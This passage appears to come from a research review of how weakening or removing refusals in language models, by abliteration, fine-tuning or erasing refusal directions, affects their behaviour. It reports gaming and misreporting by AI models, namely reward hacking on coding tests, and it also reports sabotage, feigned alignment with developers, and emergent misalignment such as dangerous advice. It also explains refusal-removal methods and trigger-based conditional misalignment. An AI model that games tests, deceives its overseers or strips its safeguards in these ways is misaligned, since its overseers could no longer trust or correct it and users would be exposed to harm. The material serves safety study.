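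Problems with how an altered model is packaged can be mistaken for side effects of the alteration. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the correct template. An earlier pilot had suggested that abliteration makes models more confident across the board, but the two versions it compared had been compressed with different software, and part of that finding reversed when he compared uncompressed versions.

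### Harmless training that weakens refusals

People who publish abliterated models intend to remove refusals, but far more people fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose, such as answering customers in a company's house style. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that such fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety, even if the training data are harmless.

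*Safety Offset Learning* proposes that the change training requires in the model's behavior is what spreads to other requests. For example, a model might wrongly refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The request and a correct answer are both harmless, but training the model to give that answer means replacing a refusal with an answer, just as training it on bomb-making instructions would. If the model learns the general lesson "refuse less", it will also refuse less often when it gets harmful requests that were never in the training data. Training it to answer a question it already answers requires no such change.

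To test this, the paper compares three kinds of training. The first used ordinary harmless instructions. The second used harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. One of the models refused 34% of these requests before training and 2% after. The third used openly harmful requests with harmful answers. A language model then scored the trained models' answers to a standard set of harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

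| Model | Ordinary harmless training | Harmless requests it tended to refuse | Harmful requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The models ranked in the same order on two other sets of harmful requests. An automatic filter flagged none of the examples in the middle condition as harmful, so a company that screens customers' fine-tuning data for harmful content would have let them through. The table is also relevant to the strong form of the claim about partial relaxation, because it shows the pattern one would expect if harm simply grows as controls weaken. The models that had learned to refuse less without seeing anything harmful did more harm than the nearly intact ones and much less than those trained to be harmful.

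The near-perfect scores after ordinary training contrast with the rise in harmful compliance that Cao and colleagues found after training on everyday instructions. The two experiments used different models, amounts of training and measures, so neither refutes the other. But they show that fine-tuning on harmless data has no single, predictable effect on refusals.

Training a model to answer requests it had refused did not always weaken its other refusals. In one comparison, the original model refused 94% of the requests in one training set and 91% in another, so both sets required about the same change in behavior. After training on the first, the model answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, and after training on the second it answered 69%. In the first set, a superficial feature marked the refused requests, and *Safety Offset Learning* suggests that the model learned to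 ignore that feature and otherwise refused as before. The effect on other refusals therefore depended on whether the model could satisfy the training with a narrow rule. The researchers ran each condition only once, but a difference of 64 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

Two other experiments in the paper bear on whether harm jumps at a threshold. In the first, the researchers raised the share of refused-but-harmless requests in a training set of 1,000 from 10% to 100%. The share of answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase above a share of 70%. This resembles a threshold, although going from 70% to 100% means replacing 300 examples, which is not a small further loosening. In the second, they kept the size of the set fixed and varied how often the original model refused the requests in it. At starting refusal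 rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, so the steepest rise came at the low end of the range. Harm rose with the share of refused requests in both experiments, but they don't consistently show a point at which it suddenly jumps.

Another experiment points to gradual change. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts before the training and 17.9% after, a rise of 12.7 points. When the researchers applied only a quarter of the training's change to the weights, the rate rose by 4 points, about a third of the full effect. They also tested random weight changes as large as those from training, a control that Fafuła's study lacked. These produced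 no detectable rise, so the size of the change alone cannot explain the effect.

The remedy was again to include refusals in the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of 47 refusals by the original model, which reduced the Korean rise more than a technique that adjusts each training step to protect safety. The added refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When the goal is to stop a model refusing harmless questions, training only on answers therefore risks teaching it to refuse less in general, but including too many refusals makes it refuse harmless questions again. López-Ávila and colleagues' pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic are one way to show a model which requests to refuse.

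### The safety gap

What a model knows limits how dangerous a drop in its refusals can be. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The most direct test would use real questions about weapons with expert answers, but publishing such a test would be dangerous. They instead multiply the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by the share of benign multiple-choice questions it answers correctly in a related field, such as biology.

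Meta's Llama-3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, answered between about 55% and 85% of the biology questions correctly, and larger models scored higher. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. Suppose every model complied with 5% of dangerous requests before and 95% after. The smallest model's estimated capability, which is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, would then rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. With safeguards on, the two look almost equally harmless, so a developer that tests only the finished product would miss most of the difference between them. The gap between estimated capability with and without safeguards widened with size in both model families that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5.

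Partial loosening also matters more in a larger model for the same reason. Raising compliance by ten points adds 0.055 to the smallest model's score and 0.085 to the largest's. These figures are rough, partly because a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The formula therefore assigns some capability even to a model that knows nothing, once its refusals are removed. The formula also overstates the danger if models are worse at planning an attack than at answering exam questions.

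The toolkit paper also tested the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered it by 10 to 30 points, while abliteration barely affected it, and the paper suggests that abliteration may be more targeted. Fafuła's results are a reason for caution about this suggestion, because a model can answer trivia as well as before and still make systematically different decisions.

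A developer can also limit what a model could do without its refusals by teaching it less that is dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported for The Next Web that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone strip its refusals, so it first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that nobody had set out to make the model good at hacking. The model had learned this from security content in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage, and Moonshot cut both while keeping ordinary programming.

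Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved far more than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Removing data this way leaves less dangerous ability to expose if the model's refusals are later weakened, though only a little less in this case. Presumably much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing software, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

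Leaving material out of a model's training is harder to reverse than a refusal, because abliteration cannot bring out knowledge the model never acquired. Someone with the weights could still train the model on the missing material, and Dombrowski and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can restore abilities that developers had tried to erase after training. Such training takes suitable data and more skill than downloading an abliterated copy.

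Kimi K3 also shows that a small safety gap does not necessarily mean a model is safe. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes found that the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations. Its safety gap for hacking must have been close to zero, because there were hardly any refusals to remove. A model with no dangerous capabilities would also have a gap near zero, so the gap means little without a measure of what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

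### What automatic tests mistake for harm

Most of these experiments use a second model to judge whether answers are harmful, and fine-tuning the tested model can make those judgments less accurate. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on five harmless datasets, one of which contained school science questions answered with a single letter. After training on that dataset, some models also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, judged many of these replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% in one Qwen model and from 7% to 36% in another. At least some of that increase came from the models losing the ability to write a sentence, which does not make them more dangerous. The researchers recommend measuring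 the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

The choice of test questions can reverse the result. After training on maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave far fewer harmful answers than before to one set of harmful requests and more to another. The result also depends on whether researchers count refusals or harmful answers. In the smallest Llama model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. In *Safety Offset Learning*, the 94% of answers without a refusal phrase had an average harm score of only 2.47 out of 5, so the collapse looks nearly total when measured by refusals but milder when measured by content.

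Results also depend on when a model is tested. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained each model on its data five times and tested it after every round. Safety generally got worse in the first two rounds and then improved, and the harm rates of the two largest models ended close to where they had started. The researchers don't know why. A study that stopped after one round would have reported damage that more of the same training would have largely undone. Developers usually keep the version that is best at its task, which here was generally the last one.

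Finally, the effects differ by language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and trained six small models on each version, including the English one. Counting repeat runs and the originals, they compared 357 models. After training in Portuguese, one Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But training the same base model in a foreign language generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. The smallest Qwen model became less compliant in nearly every language, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have deteriorated. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in safety.

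Nikkumbh and colleagues measured a rise in Korean but detected none in English, and the Korean rise was just as large when they left Korean out of the training data. A developer who trained only in English and Chinese could therefore have weakened the model's Korean refusals without knowing it. But the classifier exaggerated the rise. After training, the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that it flagged also rose by 5.5 points, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style. Three native speakers from outside the team read Korean answers from one of the training runs without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found increases of 6, 10 and 10 points, where the classifier had found 14. One of the researchers had done the same earlier with fewer prompts and found no statistically detectable increase.

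## Experiments that train one bad habit and look for others

The experiments described so far removed a model's refusals. In a larger group of studies, researchers train a model to do one bad thing, such as writing unsafe code, and check whether it starts doing others. When researchers say "emergent misalignment", they usually mean that this kind of training led to other bad behavior.

These studies often come up in arguments about relaxing controls. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and gets one that deceives its users. But neither they nor most others in the field tested what happens when a model is trained to refuse less. Teaching a model to do harm is different from no longer forbidding something, so the results apply to relaxing controls only by analogy.

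### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues began this line of research with *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

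How often it gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. On eight short ones, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

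Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, whereas most of the refusal experiments had none. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same flawed code, but its users had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so neither the amount of training nor the flawed code by itself can explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the result depends on what the answers imply about the assistant, since slipping hidden flaws into someone's program suggests malice in a way that giving a teacher requested examples does not.

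This second control is the part of the study most useful for the question of relaxation, because the two models learned to write identical code and differed only in whether anyone had asked for it. Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception to the good result. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on flawed code that had been requested, then put the usual questions inside a note about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

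### Models that keep their refusals, and models that never had them

Emergent misalignment has almost no effect on how often models refuse harmful requests. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the one trained on secure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. No model's average refusal rate changed by more than about six percentage points, and some rose. A model can therefore refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still give harmful advice to someone who asks about being bored. Refusing less and behaving maliciously are separate changes, which is why the original study also used jailbroken models as a comparison group.

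The closest thing to a test of removing controls is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which the company had never trained to refuse harmful requests and had rewarded for answering everything. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, which suggests that a lack of refusals is not enough to cause broad misalignment.

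In one of those areas, the model alarmingly suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised it. Wang and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of training the model to answer everything, and the behavior got worse after they fine-tuned the model on harmless text written by people. This spillover came from an absence of refusals, so it is much better evidence about loosening controls than anything involving insecure code. It was also much narrower than emergent misalignment.

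Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the ordinary and helpful-only models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. But when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Refusal training thus gave some protection under reinforcement learning but made no difference when the models learned from examples. Neither result suggests that a model with controls is more fragile than one without them, but these comparisons can't show whether a model with half its controls would do worse than both.

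### Replications in other models

GPT-4o was unusually susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

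Only two models met this standard in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. Three others met it in one of two runs. Larger models were generally more affected (r = 0.67), but a few very large ones account for most of that correlation. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, also with 671 billion parameters, was affected in only one of its runs.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened. They scored each behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57, compared with 0.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so small models are not safe in general. The results don't refute a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, because the largest model tested had 70 billion. The two newest models changed least, averaging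 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8's score may be an artefact, because the fine-tuning method alters fewer parts of its unusual architecture. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset.

The subject of the bad examples also matters a great deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve models they tested got worse. However, many of their test sentences concern harm and safety, so the test was close to the training material. Insecure code, the original trigger, had little effect on the eight models that Domingues and colleagues studied. The models' average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00, although discriminatory answers to other questions became more common.

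That discrepancy illustrates a wider problem with reducing misalignment to one number. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68% of pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours, most often deception. A company that checked a modified model with the usual eight questions could easily miss a change that mattered to its customers.

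### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals over about 40 training steps. The models usually learned to write insecure code well before they misbehaved elsewhere. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 with almost no change in its other behaviour, which then deteriorated sharply, as if the model had crossed a threshold.

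It also suggests a remedy, stopping training early. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet detectably misaligned. In the other two, they would have had to stop at 75% and 87% of the task. OpenAI doesn't let customers save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers made each training step much smaller. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

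Early stopping is less reliable than those figures suggest. "Not detectably misaligned" means only that the difference from the secure-code version was not statistically significant, so small effects could remain. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. In the medical-advice runs, misalignment appeared on their main test after an average of 39% of the progress on the task, and no run avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. Early stopping works when the bad habit is easy to separate from its side effects, which is least likely when the habit itself harms people.

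Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that began better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code (r = -0.60). This seems to support the view that well-controlled systems are the most fragile, but they also found that initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (r = -0.15, indistinguishable from zero). Better-aligned models may simply lose more from any fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, because a model that starts with a low score cannot drop as far.

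Other researchers have varied the share of bad examples while keeping the amount of training fixed. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of its health advice or 75% of its code was bad. Gulati and Raval report a much lower threshold in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles images, on racist remarks about photographs of faces. With 10% bad examples, its misalignment score on unrelated pictures rose from 1.4 to 39.1 out of 100, and with 100% it reached 70.7. However, they give the same score of 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a different experiment on entirely bad data, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

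Dubiński and colleagues measured in the most detail how misalignment changes with the share of bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it with instructions to format its answers as Python text. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, and at 90% the figure was only 25.0%. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, as the strong form of the claim about relaxation predicts. Extra training runs confirmed that this was not noise. However, the pattern disappears in the average over all eight questions, and the experiment varied the amount of bad training without lifting any restriction.

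### Whether good examples repair the damage

Emergent misalignment initially looked very easy to correct, which would support the argument that developers can notice and fix the problem if a loosening goes wrong. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice, though unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly more common than normal when the retraining ended.

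Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment. In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

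They also tested whether extra training could remove the problem. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, they trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then looked normal on the standard questions. When told to answer in Python format, a cue chosen to bring out the problem, it still gave misaligned answers, but only 0.41% of the time. That was about ten times the rate without the cue, and the unmodified model gave none. Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training worked much less well. The dataset that produced the 22.3% rate had four good examples for every bad one.

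A rate of 0.41% could still matter in a product that answers millions of questions. A tester would also have to guess the cue, which is a harder problem. Dubiński and colleagues knew which data had caused the trouble, but a developer with a bad batch in its training data may not.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a different doubt about easy recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the model could misbehave again.

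According to the paper's summary, rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. But the results show more clearly that the apparent immunity disappeared, since the model still recovered after the correction. The study covers one model and mainly one kind of advice, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result. It is a good reason to check whether the "good" examples in any repair experiment differ from the bad ones in some trivial way.

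Recovery can also be incomplete. Gulati and Raval gave their misaligned image model about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, and its score fell only from 70.7 to 40.8. They counted only the worst of three answers to each question, which makes any remaining fault look larger, but the original model scored 1.4 on the same measure. The evidence on recovery conflicts partly because these teams used different models, repair data and tests. A few hundred good examples can make GPT-4o pass the usual questions, but that does not mean they have undone the earlier training.

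### Explicit permission

The experiments described so far used deliberately bad examples, but models can also pick up bad habits during ordinary training. One such habit is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit with a success code before the tests have run.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in coding tasks that the company uses for real training. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developer's aims. Standard safety training afterwards removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks by itself.

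Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that hacking the tests was allowed, worked better. The model still learned to hack, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the technique in training Claude.

A plausible explanation is that training changes only what it has to. If a model cheats when it believes cheating is forbidden, training strengthens whatever makes it break rules, which may include a general tendency to act like a malicious character. If its instructions allow cheating, the model can cheat simply by following them, so training has no need to strengthen that tendency. The same explanation fits the control model that wrote flawed code on request.

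This finding is the most relevant one here for deciding how to relax a restriction. A developer that wants its model to answer hacking questions could leave the old rule in place and train the model on answers that violate it, or change the rule first and train the model on answers that comply with the new one. The inoculation results suggest that openly changing the rule first would lead to fewer other bad habits. This is an inference, because MacDiarmid and colleagues permitted cheating on tests and did not relax a refusal.

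An instruction that permits bad behavior during training can also become a cue for it later. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so that the instruction would explain the bad code. Without any instruction, the models mostly behaved well, but they gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

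In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer some questions as Hitler would. Without any countermeasure, the trained models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers when the prompt used a particular format. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Nine of ten models then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. They also made the claim at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that the instruction's wording mattered more than its meaning. When the researchers worded the instruction differently, only close copies of it triggered the claim, so the problem varies a lot with the details.

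Anthropic's models trained on their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and both features may reduce the leftover risk. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each feature separately in models trained to answer trivia questions wrongly. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, repeating the original permission led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training lowered the figure to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. Neither feature removed the effect.

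### Weaker results in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training tasks, so other groups have tried to reproduce the spread from reward hacking to other misbehavior with public models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open-weight models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but the scoring still rewarded using them. All four models learned to cheat.

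The wider effects were weak and uneven. In the most affected runs of that version, misbehaviour averaged about 4% to 6% across the tests. It reached 13% in a version where the models had learned about the loopholes from invented articles, but most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague. One model misbehaved in 65% of its answers on that test and in 10% or fewer on the others. In a version that combined the articles with the prompts, the largest model became less misaligned than before.

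Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting. A reader pointed out that a prompt asking the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of the intended effect. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that the low rates and wide error bars made the experiment hard to interpret. The low rates also meant that there was little misalignment for inoculation prompting to reduce.

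The opposite experiment would be more telling. If breaking a rule is what makes misbehaviour spread, then sternly forbidding a behaviour while rewarding the model for it should make the spread worse. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They had trained two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, to cheat on a wide variety of coding tasks. They then told an already trained model that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, but kept rewarding it for cheating. Cheating fell temporarily, then recovered. The model showed essentially no misalignment on unrelated tests, and the prohibition never appeared in its written reasoning.

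So breaking an explicit rule is not enough to make a model broadly misaligned. But if the model had learned to disregard the prohibition, it may not have been meaningfully breaking a rule. The prohibition also came late and lasted only about 50 training steps. Yudelson and Ivanov confirmed that both models become misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, so neither is immune. They suggest that varied tasks may have taught separate tricks instead of a general disposition, but they are unsure.

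A commenter on their post said that several earlier attempts to produce the effect through reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished. If that is right, the published record makes the effect look more common than it is. For now, the best evidence that permitting the bad habit limits its spread to other behavior comes from one company's models. The habit spread little in the open models, so they can't show much about whether permission helps.

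### The privacy-erosion experiment

*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a forum post from March 2026, applies these ideas to the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic over the company's ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argues that allowing such uses would create a significant risk of emergent misalignment.

To test this, the experimenters fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs each. Two contained advice that eroded privacy, one weakly and one strongly, and the third contained examples of rash action without human approval. The experimenters used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent, scored low for alignment and was not merely about the subject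 of the training.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Weak privacy erosion | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Strong privacy erosion | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Rash autonomy | 0% | 74.3 |

Training on the strong privacy data clearly increased misaligned answers. The rates are consistent with 400 answers per model, which would mean one misaligned answer at baseline and 45 after training on that data. But the other two datasets, including the only one about autonomy, had no harmful effect. The experimenters describe the work as a proof of concept and say the two null results surprised them a little.

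Even the positive result is weak evidence about the effects of lifting a usage restriction. The training data consisted of bad advice, such as telling people not to turn on two-factor authentication. A model trained on this learns to harm its user, much like one that hides flaws in a user's code. When an intelligence agency asks for a map of someone's contacts, a model that provides an accurate one may harm that person but does not deceive the agency. The two behaviours could generalise quite differently.

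Lifting the restriction might not involve any training either, since a company could change only its contract or the system prompt. A commenter similarly noted that the Pentagon could split surveillance into innocent-looking tasks without fine-tuning the model. The experimenters replied that some tasks would be hard to disguise and that pushing a model into work at the edge of its training might have unpredictable effects. They acknowledged that this would not be emergent misalignment as they had defined it.

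The choice of model is another limitation. It is a 6.9-billion-parameter research model that has had nothing like Claude's training, and the larger studies found enormous differences between models. Its size alone doesn't disqualify it, since small models can become misaligned from bad advice, and this one did. The experimenters also didn't train a control version on good privacy advice, so they can't separate the effect of the answers' content from the effect of fine-tuning on 3,000 examples.

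Most importantly, the experiments did not test whether permission changes the result. The researchers mention inoculation prompting but set it aside as brittle, even though a change in the usage rules would alter whether the behaviour is openly allowed. A closer test would start with a large model that refuses surveillance requests and train one copy to carry them out under a rule that now allows it. A second copy would learn the same answers with the old ban still in its instructions, and a third would train on an equal number of harmless analysis tasks. Comparing all three with the original on unrelated questions, with and without mentions of surveillance, would show how much of any spread to other behaviour came from relaxing the rule.

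## Studies of what changes inside the model

Experiments on refusals and bad habits show that the effects of a narrow change can spread, but they don't explain why. To find out, researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer of its network while processing text. If all refusals depend on one mechanism, weakening it should make the model refuse less on every subject. If training changes the character the model plays, the effects should reach well beyond refusals. A partial relaxation needs different precautions in each case.

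### One direction for many refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that refusals share a mechanism. A model's activations at one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand, which can be pictured as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged the positions for harmful requests and, separately, for harmless ones, and called the line from the harmless average to the harmful average the refusal direction.

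They tested it in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the part of the activations that lay along this direction, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Abliteration grew out of this finding. When they added more of the direction, the models refused harmless requests. One model, asked how yoga benefits physical health, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

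If a single direction controlled all refusal, nobody could use it to loosen refusal on just one subject. Later, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal. They found several independent ones, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed that altering one direction can still affect another at right angles to it, so knowing the directions is not enough to predict whether a change will spread.

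Some side effects of removing refusal come from choosing the direction imprecisely. Erasing the averaged direction lowered one Gemma model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Erasing the direction found by Wollschläger and colleagues lowered it only to 56.7.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds had nothing to do with safety, such as declining a request that is too incomplete to answer. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. This is partly because the researchers added the directions at strengths chosen to produce many refusals,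 but the directions also had much the same effect at lower strengths.

Erasing the directions gave a different result. When the direction for any one kind of refusal was erased in Gemma, the model complied with at most 14% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Erasing a combined direction, computed from all 11 kinds, raised this to 81%. Erasing the combined direction led to compliance with 70% of such requests in Llama and 87% in Qwen, although in Qwen a few single-category directions also reached half or more. To explain this, Joad and colleagues propose that all refusals share a small core of features, and that other, specialised features mostly affect how the model words a refusal.

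In these tests, tightening spread more easily than loosening. But Joad and colleagues also report that erasing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of other refusals in place. This is hard to reconcile with their mixed test, where erasing the general safety direction unlocked only 2% to 14% of the refused requests.

The basis for refusal also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended specifically on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. Loosening a control could therefore affect only the targeted behavior in one company's model but spread to other behaviors in another's.

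### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that starts answering harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but fail to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives evidence that recognizing harm and refusing can occur separately. Pushing activations along a "harmfulness" direction led models to judge harmless instructions harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgment of harm.

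Cao and colleagues looked for the same separation in their 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 of which had become at least 10 points more compliant with harmful requests. For each original model they trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to score how harmful a request looks. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. This tested whether the fine-tuned models still stored information about harm in the same form, since newly trained probes could have found it even if the form had changed.

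Probes applied at the last word of the request could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even in the worst case, the probe ranked only about 13 pairs in 10,000 the wrong way round.

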